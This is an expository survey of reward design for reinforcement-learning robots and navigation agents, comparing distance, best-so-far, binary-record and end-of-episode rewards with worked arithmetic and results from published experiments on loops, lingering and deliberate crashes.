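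Path distance can also do harm, as the last row shows. In three of the ten runs with the path potential, the agent never learned and looped until time ran out. One possible cause is the small reward that a negative potential gives for standing still. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (about 2.5 to 2.8) than one that reached the goal (2.1). Khabibullaev and Dandekar then raised the potential by 1, so that standing still brought a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the cause remains unknown.

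The advantage is larger in fast flight. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones to fly among trees and cylinders, rewarding reductions in either distance. They flew each version 400 times at each speed, in new scenes made of cylinders, frames and thin poles.

| Target speed | Success, straight-line distance | Success, path distance |
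|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 51.75% | 62.25% |
| 5 m/s | 35% | 67.75% |
| 7 m/s | 21.25% | 56.25% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 43.75% |

Only the reward used the map, so the drones needed it only during training and steered by a depth camera in flight. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) also uses a map only in training, for indoor robots. Its reward is the reduction in path distance, minus 0.0001 per step, plus 2.5 on arrival. Without the path term, the agent failed completely.

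Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *GRIDTOPIX*, doubt that rewarding reduced distance will extend to harder tasks. Checking whether a task is done is usually easy, but working out how far it is from done can take a search that no known algorithm finishes in reasonable time. They trained an agent with arrival rewards alone in a simplified top-down copy of each building, then used it to teach an agent that sees through a camera. The camera agent scored 64 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines success with how direct the route was. An agent trained directly on camera images scored 55 with path-distance rewards and 0 with arrival rewards.

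In open space, a designer can replace the grid of cells with a graph. Luo and Cai (2025), in *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation*, scatter random points over the free space, join neighbours wherever a straight line between them hits nothing, and compute each point's distance to the goal along the connections. The agent earns a fixed reward when it reaches a point nearer the goal than any it has reached before in the episode. Luo and Cai compared this with an earlier method that rewards the agent for following a single planned route. Both methods succeeded every time when that route was open. When an obstacle blocked it, the single-route method always failed, but the graph method still succeeded nearly 100% of the time because the graph contains other routes. The designer must build the graph before training, though, and run a new search for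 each new goal.

If a robot builds its map as it goes, its path distance is wrong until it has seen the walls. *ScanDreamer* (2026) computes progress for a drone on the drone's own map and penalises the step that reveals a wall. Suppose the point robot in the U starts with an empty map. It first estimates that the goal is 2 m away, loses 6.4 when it sees the closed end and its path distance jumps to 8.4 m, and gains 8.4 on the way round. The total is 2, as it should be, and flying into a dead end and out again gives no net reward. A newly seen opening can also make the distance drop suddenly, so *ScanDreamer* limits the gain in each step to three times the distance flown plus 5 cm. It doesn't limit losses, so the cap can't create a loop that gives net reward.

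### Staying close instead of arriving

Some rewards pay for closeness itself at every step, and not for its change. Take

r = 1/(1 + d²)

which is 0.04 at 5 m, 0.5 at 1 m and almost 1 beside the goal. Suppose the episode ends with a bonus of 50 when the point robot comes within 10 cm. If the robot stops just outside, it earns about 0.99 per step, and with γ = 0.99 that is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or about 99. If it drives in, it gets 50 and nothing more. The best policy is to drive up to the goal and stop. Hovering for a while and then going in is worth something between 50 and 99, so it never beats hovering for good.

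The bonus therefore has to exceed the closeness reward divided by 1 − γ, which is about 100 here and would be about 1,000 with γ = 0.999. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) gives a navigating robot at most 1 per step for closeness and 2,000 for arriving, which is enough for any γ below 0.9995. A designer can avoid the calculation by letting the episode continue after arrival, because the robot then gets the most reward by standing on the goal. Some legged robots learn from position rewards that work this way. Rewarding the change in closeness also works, since 1/(1 + d²) then becomes a potential.

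Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026), in *SCoCaT*, prove for spacecraft docking the general result that if entering the goal ends the episode without a reward, hovering outside for a reward of R per step is worth R/(1 − γ), and entering at any time is worth less. Their training runs had a similar result for a related reason. They used a safety method that treats each breach of a limit as a chance that the episode ends there, which shrinks all later rewards. One limit was a speed of 5 cm/s within 50 cm of the dock, so breaches were most likely where the craft had to go. With γ = 0.99, a 30% chance of termination at every step cuts the value of staying in the dock to 2.3% of what it would otherwise be.

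In simulations, floating platforms trained this way entered the docking zone in 54% of episodes but spent only 1.4% of the time inside, and never completed a docking. Arora and colleagues added a second estimate of future reward, which counts 1 for every step spent correctly docked and ignores the safety terminations. Staying docked is then worth about 100, while hovering is worth at most about 10 because their ordinary reward never exceeds 0.099 per step. Docking success rose to 91%, while compliance with the safety limits fell only from 99.4% to 98.8%. On a simulated small satellite, which is harder to control, success rose from 0 to 61%.

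An agent may also linger when lingering is not the best policy. In *Sight Over Site*, Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to find a place from which it could see a target, and gave it a reward of up to 0.2 per step for facing the target. It learned to turn on the spot until the episode timed out after 100 steps. If the other rewards already had their final values, this earned at most about 5 (20 for facing the target, minus 5 for the steps and 10 for running out of time), while success alone earned 10. But turning on the spot also avoided collisions, which carried a penalty of 10. The researchers added a penalty of 0.5 per step for staying within about 9 cm of the same place for more than three steps, so waiting longer than that reduced the robot's total reward.

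### An underwater vehicle that earns its position

Mari, Nawaf and Drap (2025), in *Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, trained a small underwater vehicle to cross a rectangular area with about ten obstacles. They measure its progress p from 0 at the entrance to 1 at the exit, and the reward is

r = b p if p has risen since the last step, and 0 otherwise

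with b a constant. The condition concerns the change in p, but the amount depends on its level. A tiny gain near the exit earns almost b, while a full stride near the entrance earns almost nothing. Retreat costs nothing, so a vehicle can move back and earn the same level again.

The vehicle can't hover, because it covers a fixed distance at every step and chooses only how far to turn, up to 45° either way. If it turns 45° every time, it returns to its starting point after eight steps and can make progress on four of them. At p = 0.9 that earns an average of 0.45 b per step. With the γ = 0.95 that Mari and colleagues use, circling forever is worth about 9 b, so a smaller success reward would not be worth collecting. The rule as written also doesn't restrict the bonuses for crossing the quarter, half and three-quarter marks to the first crossing, so a circle across one of these lines could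 earn more.

The paper reports no circling. The vehicle reached the exit in 55 of 100 test episodes, hit an obstacle in 17 and left the area in 28, so no episode ended with it still circling when time ran out. The success reward may have been large enough to discourage circling, which is also risky among obstacles.

The 28 exits are harder to interpret. Mari and colleagues attribute them to the vehicle's wide detours around obstacles. A reward that gives the full amount for any gain, however small, also favours long routes over direct ones, because a longer route has more rewarded steps. Mari and colleagues compared the vehicle with a conventional planner, which succeeded in 8 episodes, but not with a vehicle trained on a different reward, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

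### When crashing is cheaper than travelling

A penalty of d per step removes the reason to linger. In the reward Hao used for a robot arm, for example, reaching the goal stops the penalties and adds a bonus. But a crash that ends the episode also stops the penalties.

If the point robot starts 3 m from the goal and drives there at 1 m/s, its penalty is 3 on the first step, 2.98 on the second, and so on for 150 steps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is about 146. Crashing on the first step ends the episode with a total penalty of 3.

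| Distance from the goal | Cost of driving there | Cost of never getting closer | Cost of crashing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 22 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 m | 146 | 300 | 3 |
| 5 m | 318 | 500 | 5 |

From 3 m, driving to the goal is better than crashing only if the crash penalty is above 143. That is enough only for a robot that already knows the way. An untrained robot that wanders around 3 m from the goal loses about 300 on average, so it will learn to crash unless the penalty exceeds 297. A penalty above γ/(1 − γ), here 99, times the robot's largest possible distance from the goal is safe. The signed distance reward needs no such penalty in the open, because crashing at once earns 0 and driving to the goal earns more.

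In *Imagined Potential Games*, agents with a high collision penalty kept so far from the walls that they never entered the hallway. With a low penalty, they collided on purpose to escape the accumulating negative rewards, especially where they had to back up to let others pass. The remedy was a minimum reward of 0.01 per step for each agent still alive. This removes the reason to crash, but it can also reward going back and forth, because backward steps earn at least the minimum too.

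*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot to get out of a dead end, with a crash penalty of 500 so that no shaping gain can make up for a crash. The shaping reward is the robot's speed plus its turning rate plus its velocity toward the exit. This sum is never negative, so the robot can't avoid penalties by crashing early. Lingering is the more likely problem. A robot that shuttles back and forth at 1 m/s earns 2 per step forward and 0 per step backward, for a discounted total of about 100 with γ = 0.99. The reward of 500 for getting out is still larger after discounting if the robot can get out within about 160 steps.

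The sign of the reward matters in the same way when a program learns the reward from demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020) tests this with an agent that can either move between two states until time runs out or end the episode early, with a reward of either +1 or −1 per step. A learning method biased toward early endings does well when the reward is −1 and badly when it is +1. In the grid tasks of *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with only positive rewards always continued until time ran out. Negative rewards worked best where success was the only way to end an episode. In a task with other endings, they produced shorter episodes but fewer successes than neutral rewards did.

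*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reaches the same result for a theoretical agent that knows its environment exactly. Shifting the agent's range of rewards downward can make it seek death instead of avoiding it, because death counts as a reward of 0 both before and after the shift.

Potential-based shaping can't make crashing the best policy, but it can make crashing look attractive during training. With Φ = −d and a final potential of 0, the last step earns the whole remaining distance as reward, whether the agent reaches the goal or dies. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid, where the potential at the start is −1, stepping into the lava halfway to the goal earned 0.5, while the best step toward the goal earned 0.12. The discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 either way, but only the agent that reaches the goal also earns the task's reward.

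Early in training, agents with shaping died more often. Over the first 500,000 steps with the 7×7 view, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, 29% with the path potential and 23% without shaping. With the smaller view, the figures were 58%, 43% and 19%. Some of the extra deaths probably occurred because the straight line to the goal crosses the lava.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the straight-line potential in the cells beside the lava to keep the agent away. With the 7×7 view, 56% of early episodes still ended in lava. That makes sense because lowering the potential in those cells increases the reward for stepping from them into the lava.

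## Paying only for new progress, or only at the end

The signed distance reward makes shuttling pointless by penalizing every retreat, but the same penalty keeps the robot behind the U-shaped wall. A best-so-far reward removes the penalty. It rewards the robot only for getting closer to the goal than at any earlier point in the episode, so the robot can't be rewarded twice for the same stretch of floor.

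### Each metre pays once

Let b(t) be the smallest distance to the goal that the robot has reached in the first t steps. The next step earns

r = max(b(t) − d(t+1), 0)

If the reward is positive, d(t+1) becomes the new record. The point robot starts with a record of 5 m. When it drives 1 m toward the goal, it receives a reward of 1 and its record falls to 4 m. It receives nothing for backing up to the start or for driving the same metre again. It receives its next reward when it is closer than 4 m.

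Under the best-so-far reward, each reward equals the amount by which the record falls, so the rewards over an episode add up to d(0) − b(T), which can't exceed the starting distance of 5 m. A robot that steps forward and back for 20 seconds receives 0.02. The one-sided reward has almost the same formula, with the previous distance in place of the record, but it gives 10 for the same behavior.

*DexPBT* (2023) uses this formula for robot hands mounted on arms. The hand earns reward for each new smallest distance to an object and, after picking it up, for each new smallest distance between the object and its target. If the object must also face the right way, the distance is the largest gap between matching points on the object and the target, so one record covers both position and orientation. *Harmonic Mobile Manipulation* (2023) applies the formula to a home robot that drives up to an object,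 and the reward stops once the robot arrives.

Not penalizing retreat matters most where the route leads backward for a long time. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) presents a benchmark built from 58 levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* video games. The score rises as the player moves right and falls as it moves left. In one level the player has to go right, then a long way left, then right again, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get back past the point where the retreat began. For training, Nichol and colleagues instead rewarded only increases in the player's largest horizontal position so far, and report that this gave a "sizable performance boost".

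They add that the new reward still doesn't signal when or how to go back. Their agents choose about 15 actions a second, so the retreat and return take 300 to 450 steps, all without reward. With γ = 0.99, the next reward is discounted to between 1% and 5% of its full value when the agent has to turn round.

The point robot has the same problem behind its wall. Driving round the wall now has a discounted return of about 0.05, compared with 0 for standing still, so the detour is the best policy even without a reward for arriving. But the robot has to drive 6.4 m round the wall before it gets any reward.

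Some designers use the record because they can't compute the path distance. Jain and colleagues trained two agents to carry a piece of furniture together, using a reward from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. Each location of the furniture corresponds to more than 400,000 states of the task, which made finding shortest routes impractical. They instead measured distance along rows and columns, ignoring walls, and rewarded only new minimum distances. The agents succeeded in 58% of episodes with this reward and in about 1% without it. The comparison doesn't include a signed version, so it shows that the agents needed some progress reward but not whether they needed one based on the record.

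The record can also be a novelty score. *ContactExplorer* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a robot hand for touching an object in new ways. It scores each step by how rarely each finger has touched that part of the object before, and gives a reward only when the score beats the best one in the episode, so the hand can't keep collecting reward by repeating a sequence it has already found. The score is an average over the fingers and never exceeds 1, which limits the total reward for each episode. However, after one very unusual grip, a less unusual one gets no reward until the next episode.

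### The record is part of the state

Suppose the point robot is 3 m from the goal. If it has never been closer, it earns reward from its next step on, and driving straight to the goal has a discounted return of about 1.56. If it has already come within 1 m of the goal and backed away, it earns nothing for the next 2 m, and the same drive has a discounted return of about 0.29.

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from the present state. It compares this estimate with the reward the agent then collects to determine whether an action was better or worse than expected. With a best-so-far reward, a critic that receives only the robot's position has to give the same estimate whether the robot is at its record or behind it. Wang and colleagues, who train their *APEX* humanoid with such a reward, therefore add the record to the critic's input. The policy doesn't receive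 the record, so the physical robot doesn't need to track it.

Treating the record as part of the state also explains why the robot can't keep collecting reward by moving back and forth. One step forward and one step back earn 0.02 and return the robot to its starting position, but the record has fallen from 5 m to 4.98 m and can't rise again during the episode, so repeating the two steps earns nothing. The reward is the change in the potential Φ = −b, which is a function of the state (position and record). If the new record is multiplied by γ and the final potential is set to zero, the reward becomes potential-based shaping and leaves the best policy unchanged.

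### Losing ground after a record

A robot that comes within 20 cm of the goal and then drives back to its starting point earns 4.8, the same as a robot that stops 20 cm short. Similarly, in *DexPBT*, a hand that drops an object near its target keeps the reward it earned for carrying the object there. It earns no further progress reward until it picks the object up and carries it closer to the target than before, so most of its incentive to try again has to come from the separate reward for success.

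Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fiatlux*, use a record for one task and a signed reward for another because of this difference. In their benchmark, a simulated humanoid has to put a step ladder under a light fixture, climb it, exchange the bulb and leave the old one in a crate. They explain that rewarding records would let a policy carry the old bulb almost to the crate, drop it, and keep nearly full credit for disposal.

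For the full task they therefore turn each distance into a potential between 0 and 1,

Φ(t) = clamp((d(0) − d(t))/d(0), 0, 1)

where clamp is another name for clip, and pay Φ(t) − Φ(t−1) at each step. The total depends only on where the bulb ends up. Because they divide by the starting distance, a complete delivery has the same value from any starting position. Taking the old bulb out of its socket needs a different potential, since its distance from the socket starts near zero and should grow. Its potential is the clearance divided by 10 cm, with the same limits.

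The clamp is harmless here because it limits the potential, not the change in potential. If the bulb moves farther away than it was at the start, the potential stays at 0, and bringing it back to the starting distance gives no reward. A floor on the reward for each step, however, lets the agent collect reward by moving the bulb back and forth.

In a separate task where the robot only has to climb the ladder, Bushuyeu and colleagues reward each new maximum height. They reason that a fall ends the episode and carries its own penalty, so they don't also need to take back the reward for height. But new height adds 500 per metre and a fall subtracts 200, before any scaling that applies to both, so a fall cancels only 40 cm of climbing. The robot's pelvis has to rise from about 0.8 m to 1.82 m, which adds a little over 500 in total. A robot that climbs most of the way and falls therefore still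 gets more reward than one that never leaves the floor. Missing the success bonus, which also has a weight of 500, reduces its reward more than the fall penalty does.

A new bulb stays in its socket without further effort, so a reward for having it in place could encourage the robot to linger. Bushuyeu and colleagues therefore give the bonus of 5 for inserting the bulb only on the first step when it is in place. If they gave it at every step, a robot with γ = 0.99 could collect about 500 by waiting, while a perfect run earns at most 55. They tested a robot that does nothing, one that moves at random and a pretrained model, but they trained none of them on these rewards, so the reasoning behind the two rules remains untested in training.

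### A penalty for every step without a record

*APEX* uses the record differently. Let x(t) be the measure of progress, with larger values better, and let x\*(t) be the best value before step t. The reward is

r = 0 if x(t) > x\*(t), and −1 otherwise

This reward is never positive, and the robot can avoid the penalty only by beating its own best at every step. The table compares three rewards over 1,000 steps, without discounting. The binary penalty stops when the robot reaches the goal, as in *APEX*.

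| What the point robot does | Signed distance | Best-so-far distance | Binary record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the goal at 1 m/s and stays | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Backs away 1 m, then drives to the goal and stays | 5 | 5 | −100 |
| Creeps toward the goal at 5 cm/s | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Steps forward and back | 0 | 0.02 | −999 |
| Drives to 20 cm from the goal, returns to the start and stays | 0 | 4.8 | −760 |

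The binary form penalises lost ground, unlike the paying form, because the robot gets a reward of −1 for every step it needs to return to its record. It also favours the detour round the wall. With γ = 0.99, the return is −100 for standing at the closed end and about −96 for going round.

Wang and colleagues chose the binary form because it gives the same reward for a small improvement as for a large one, so a climbing robot can move slowly and carefully while it shifts its weight onto a new support. A reward that grows with the speed of progress pushes the robot to hurry, and the penalties for hard impacts then have to counteract that.

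This also makes creeping toward the goal score as well as reaching it. In the table, the robot that creeps at 5 cm/s scores 0, although it is still 4 m away when time runs out. Adding even a small penalty for effort makes creeping the better policy. *APEX* has many such penalties, on joint speeds, accelerations, power and contact forces, so its other terms have to make finishing worthwhile.

Part of the robot's reason to finish quickly comes from how the reward measures a climb. It keeps separate records for the height of the robot's lower body and the forward position of its centre of mass. At every step, the robot loses 4 for each record it doesn't beat. Walking up to the platform moves the centre of mass forward but barely raises the lower body, so the robot loses about 4 per step. It may lose 8 per step while it holds still to place a leg. Both penalties end when it reaches the goal,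 so a robot that can't improve both records at every step gains by finishing sooner.

The movement of a real body also puts creeping at a disadvantage. Suppose a torso creeps forward at 5 cm/s while swaying 1 cm either way once a second. After each forward sway it drops back from the farthest point it has reached, so it makes no new progress for about a third of every second. At 0.5 m/s, the same sway never moves it backward.

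*APEX* also rewards finishing. In the last second of an episode, a robot that has reached its goal receives up to 7 per step for holding the right posture. This reward has little influence early in the episode. At 50 steps a second and γ = 0.99, it is worth at most about 14 to a robot 300 steps before it begins, which is less than the penalty for going four steps without improving one record.

The survival bonus of 15 per step gives a robot that finds no way up a reason to avoid falling. Standing still carries a penalty of 8 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of −800 with γ = 0.99, and a fall that ends the episode also carries a penalty of 800. Without the bonus, the robot would therefore do no worse by falling than by standing still. With it, standing still gives a net reward of 7 per step. The bonus doesn't discourage creeping, because a robot receives it equally whether it creeps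 or climbs.

This doesn't rule out creeping as the best policy under the *APEX* reward, but the trained humanoid did climb onto the platforms.

### Rewards that pay once per place or stage

Other researchers keep a list of places instead of a single record. Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, trained agents to find their way through London, Paris and New York in Google Street View, moving from one panoramic photograph to the next. An agent reaches its goal when it comes within 100 m. Between 200 m and 100 m, it can earn an early reward of

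r = max(0, min(1, (200 − d)/100)) × arrival reward

where d is its distance to the goal in metres. It receives this only once for each panorama, and only if its distance is falling. Mirowski and colleagues added these conditions so that the agent would go to the goal and not harvest early rewards around it.

The panoramas are about 10 m apart on average, so an agent that walks straight to the goal passes some at about 190 m, 180 m and so on down to 110 m, and collects about 4.5 times the arrival reward on the way. Without the once-only condition, it could keep stepping between 120 m and 110 m and earn 0.9 of the arrival reward each time it moved closer. With the condition, the total depends on how many panoramas lie near the goal. The agent can still approach along one street, go back out without reward, and collect more along another street.

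Mirowski and colleagues limited the reward to the last 200 m before the goal for a separate reason. A larger radius made learning easier, but they worried that an agent would follow the rising rewards and never learn to use its description of the goal. To help it learn long journeys, they started training with goals within 500 m and gradually moved them farther away.

Jain and colleagues also used a football task with a coarser version of this reward. Three players start near the opponents' goal, and the area in front of them is split into three regions. The team earns 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each region and 1 for scoring. Passing the ball back and forth can therefore add at most 0.3.

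Hundt, Killeen and colleagues (2019), in *Good Robot!*, ended a trial as soon as the robot lost progress, instead of keeping a record of past progress. They trained a robot arm to stack four cubes or put four in a row by choosing at each step where to push, grasp or place. Their baseline reward was 1 for each successful grasp or placement and 0.1 for a push. In one run the arm kept picking up a block and putting it back in the same spot. It succeeded in 99% of its grasps but never completed a trial.

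Their remedy compares the height of the stack, or the length of the row, before and after each action. If this value has dropped, the action earns 0 and the program resets the scene. Because a trial can't continue after a loss, the current value is always the highest reached in that trial. In simulation, the arm completed 13% of trials at best with the baseline reward and 94% on average with the new rule. Multiplying the reward by the progress so far raised the average to 97%.

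Hundt and colleagues also tried crediting an action for later rewards only up to the next failed action. If a badly placed block makes the stack topple two moves later, placing it gets no credit for the blocks the arm stacks after the fall. With this version, the arm completed 96% of stacks but only 80% of rows.

The gain over the baseline is too large to attribute to chance, even with two runs per version. But the rule both withholds the reward and resets the scene, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Resetting also rules out every route that requires losing progress first. If progress were measured by straight-line distance, the point robot behind its wall would be reset to its starting position after its first step toward the opening.

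### Paying only in the last second

A designer can also ignore the whole journey and pay only for where the robot is when time runs out. Rudin and colleagues used this end-of-episode reward for their four-legged robot:

r = (1/T_r) × 1/(1 + d²) if t > T − T_r, and 0 otherwise

where d is the distance to the target in metres, T is the length of the episode (6 seconds) and T_r is the length of the paying period (1 second). The robot can go straight to the target, take a detour, slow down before a jump or arrive early and wait. As long as it is at the target for the last second, it earns the same task reward. A robot that reaches the target and then wanders off earns little, whereas a best-so-far reward would have paid it in full.

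If the robot received a reward of 1/(1 + d²) throughout the episode, it would collect more by arriving sooner. Rudin and colleagues expected this to produce needlessly aggressive movements. When the reward comes only at the end, the robot can reduce its penalties for torque, collisions, abrupt actions and hard footfalls without losing any task reward, as long as it still arrives. The reward period can't be too short, though, because the robot would learn to jump or lean toward the target at the last moment.

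The early direction-only bonus ends when this task reward reaches half its maximum. A robot 1 m from the target earns half the maximum, so by the time the bonus ends, the robots typically finish close to the target. Targets start between 1 m and 5 m away, and a robot that never moves would average only about 15% of the maximum.

Discounting teaches the robot to wait and then run to the target at the last moment. Moving brings larger penalties than standing still, and discounting makes a penalty count for less the later it comes. The task reward can't correct this, because it always comes at the same time and is no larger if the robot arrives early.

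Suppose the point robot's target is 2 m away and the reward period starts after 250 steps. Walking at 1 m/s incurs an energy penalty of c per step, and running at 2 m/s incurs four times as much. With γ = 0.99, walking to the target immediately gives a total discounted penalty of about 63c. If the robot waits 200 steps and then runs, it uses twice as much energy, but the discounted penalty is only about 21c.

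Rudin and colleagues counter this with a stalling penalty:

r = −1 if the robot moves at less than 0.1 m/s and is more than 0.5 m from the target, and 0 otherwise

The robot can stand still without penalty once it has arrived, but until then it must keep moving to avoid one. The penalty doesn't depend on direction, so the robot could avoid it by pacing slowly on the spot. The other penalties discourage this, because pacing takes effort without bringing the robot closer.

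The value of a position now depends on how much time is left, just as it depends on the record under a best-so-far reward. A robot 4 m from the target can still earn the full reward with five seconds left, but not with half a second left. Rudin and colleagues therefore give the remaining time to both the policy and the critic. This also lets an operator control the robot's speed after training. The robot walks slowly and carefully when the operator gives it plenty of time, and speeds up when the operator shortens the time.

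The critic still has to predict a reward that comes only in the last second and only if the robot hasn't crashed, which is harder than predicting a reward at every step. Rudin and colleagues found that a change of random seed could make a training run fail. They shortened the episodes from 20 seconds to 6 and doubled the number of steps each robot takes between updates. They also dropped a common adjustment that treats the end of an episode as if the task continued, since this task ends when the time is up.

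## What the experiments that compare them found

Arithmetic shows which shortcuts a reward allows, but an agent may not find them, or other terms in its reward may discourage it from using them. To see what agents do, researchers train the same robot on the same task with several rewards. In one of the widest of these comparisons, a humanoid climbs onto a platform.

### Seven rewards for one climb

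Wang and colleagues trained their humanoid in simulation on platforms between 55 and 85 cm high. It started 15 to 35 cm from the edge, turned up to 60° to either side. They replaced their best-so-far reward with each of six alternatives, keeping the weights and other settings the same, except that one alternative had weaker penalties for hard contact. They tested each trained policy in 1,000 trials with random platforms and starting positions.

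| Task reward | Reward per step | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Best-so-far | −4 for each of two records it fails to beat | Climbed up in 98.8% of trials |
| Velocity tracking | Up to 4 for matching a forward speed of 0.5 to 1 m/s, up to 4 for matching a turning rate | Got stuck at the edge |
| Arrival plus novelty | 8 at the goal, plus a reward for unfamiliar states | Explored irrelevant states and failed to climb |
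| Closeness | 8/(1 + d²) | Found no balance between climbing and limiting its contact forces |
| Closeness, weaker force penalties | 8/(1 + d²) | Jumped at the platform with its whole body |
| Direction only | 8 × cosine | Went back and forth at the edge |
| Increment | 4 for each of two measures that has risen since the last step | Went back and forth at the edge |

With the best-so-far reward, the hardest contact in a trial averaged 638 N, with a standard deviation of 479 N. Wang and colleagues call these forces safe, but their penalty starts at 500 N, so the average was above that threshold and some trials must have gone far over it. The physical robot completed 44 of 45 climbs onto platforms of 60, 70 and 80 cm. The researchers did not try the alternatives on the robot because they considered the impacts too dangerous.

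The weights explain much of the trouble with the closeness reward. The goal lies 50 cm in from the edge, so a robot that faces the platform squarely starts 65 to 85 cm away and earns between 4.6 and 5.6 per step before it moves. Climbing onto the platform adds at most 3.4 per step. The penalty for a contact force of F newtons, when F is above the threshold, is exp(0.01 (F − 500)) − 1. One step at 1,000 N is therefore penalized by 147, as much as the extra reward from more than 40 steps at the goal. With the penalty cut to a tenth, the same force is penalized by 15. The robot then reached the goal, but with sudden impacts and high joint torques.

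Velocity tracking gave the robot a high reward even when it got stuck. With a command of 0.5 m/s forward and no turn, a robot that stands at the edge earns about 5.5 of a possible 8 per step. The humanoid of Zhu and colleagues could similarly earn a high reward by turning on the spot.

The robots trained with the direction-only and increment rewards repeatedly retreated abruptly and then advanced slowly. A robot with 29 joints thus learned the same loop that was worked out earlier for the point robot.

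The meaning of the increment result depends on the formula, which Wang and colleagues describe in two ways. The text calls it the difference between the previous and the current distance to the goal. That would be a signed reward, so going back and forth would earn nothing. The appendix instead lists a binary indicator that gives 4 if the lower body is higher than it was one step earlier, and another 4 if the centre of mass is farther forward. With this version, retreating carries no penalty and a tiny advance earns as much as a long stride. The robot's behaviour fits the appendix, as does the researchers' explanation that the reward depends only on the direction of motion.

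The experiment is therefore good evidence against binary increments, but it doesn't test the signed distance reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that rewards based on momentary motion or the distance to the goal either push the robot to unsafe speed or trap it in a loop. That conclusion covers more rewards than they tried.

Even for the binary version, the comparison changes both the use of a record and the sign of the reward. Both rewards switch off when the robot reaches its goal, which ends a penalty under the best-so-far reward but ends a positive reward of up to 8 per step under the increment reward. Only the posture reward in the last second replaces that positive reward, so a robot that climbs quickly would earn less than one that stays at the edge and keeps moving. The increment reward therefore gives the robot a reason to linger as well as to shuttle. A penalty of 4 for each step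 without an increment would have separated the effect of the record from the effect of the sign.

The 1,000 trials measure how reliably a trained policy climbs, but measuring how reliably a reward produces such a policy requires repeating the training.

### Removing one term at a time

In *Robust Brachiation on a Life-Sized Dual-Arm Robot Using Waypoint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Iwata, Kawaharazuka and colleagues tested the parts of a progress reward separately. Their robot has two arms with hooks for hands and swings along a row of bars. To move a hand forward, it follows five waypoints that lead the hook back off its bar, forward underneath the bars, and over the target bar from above. The reward for following them has three terms. The position term rewards the hand for being close to the next waypoint and coming from the right side. The progress term is the decrease in the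 remaining distance, as a share of the distance between waypoints. The waypoint reward is a fixed amount for reaching the waypoint.

The robot was trained with all eight combinations of the waypoint, position and progress rewards, and scored by how many bars it reached per episode. It learned to swing only if it had the waypoint reward and at least one of the other two. It reached 0.9 bars on average with the waypoint and position rewards, and 1.3 with the waypoint and progress rewards. All three together worked best. The robot did not learn to swing from the waypoint reward alone, which is usual for a sparse reward.

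The progress term also failed on its own, perhaps because little of its reward depends on finishing each leg. At the start of training, the hand has to come within 3% of the distance between waypoints before the next one becomes the target. A hand that stops with 10% of the distance left has already received 90% of the progress reward for that leg.

The difference between 0.9 and 1.3 bars is probably too small to rank the two terms. In another experiment, Iwata and colleagues trained the robot three times with each of four versions of the position term, and the runs with the version that measured only distance had a standard deviation of about one bar. With that version, the robot often learned to bring its hand to the bar from below, where the hook can't catch, so straight-line distance to the target was as misleading here as it is when a wall is in the way. A version that measured only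 direction reached 0.26 bars, and one that multiplied distance by direction reached 2.6.

### Paying throughout or only at the end

In 2022, Rudin and colleagues compared three rewards for their four-legged robot: velocity tracking, the closeness reward 1/(1 + d²) given throughout the episode, and their own reward, which uses the same formula but only in the last second. They trained each policy on a single type of terrain and looked for the hardest version it could cross 95% of the time.

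| Terrain | Velocity tracking | Closeness throughout | Closeness in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs (height of a step) | 0.22 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps (height) | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.2 m |
| Obstacles (length) | 0.35 m | none | 0.85 m |
| Gap (width) | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit (depth) | 0.1 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The robot trained with the end-of-episode reward did best on every terrain, although its test was harder. It had to finish within 50 cm of a target 5 m away without crashing. The velocity-tracking robot passed if it covered 4 m within 8 seconds, even if it crashed afterwards.

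Rudin and colleagues write that the closeness reward beat velocity tracking on most terrains, but their table shows it ahead on only three of the six. Velocity tracking did better on stairs, slopes and obstacles, but much worse at gaps and pits, where a robot has to change speed sharply or climb with its knees.

The last two columns are the fairer comparison, because they use the same formula and penalties and differ only in timing. Changing the timing nearly doubled the width of the gap the robot could cross. The velocity-tracking column differs from the others in the reward, the commands the robot receives and the test it has to pass. Even the fairer comparison is biased against the closeness reward, because Rudin and colleagues did not tune it further.

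They also compared the effort of walking on flat ground, measured as the sum of squared motor torques per metre, which is proportional to the heat lost in the motors. To make a robot trained with the end-of-episode reward walk at a steady speed, they kept its target 3 m ahead and its remaining time constant. At low speeds, the velocity-tracking robot needed more effort than the other two. At high speeds, all three needed about the same, with the closeness reward doing slightly better than the end-of-episode reward. On the physical robot, the end-of-episode policy also needed less effort than velocity tracking at low speed. They didn't test the closeness policy there because they expected aggressive movements that could damage the robot.

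The velocity-tracking robot trotted, while the other two developed an uneven three-phase gait and moved diagonally. In each training run with the end-of-episode reward, the robot also learned to walk in one random direction, so it turned around when it should have walked backward or sideways.

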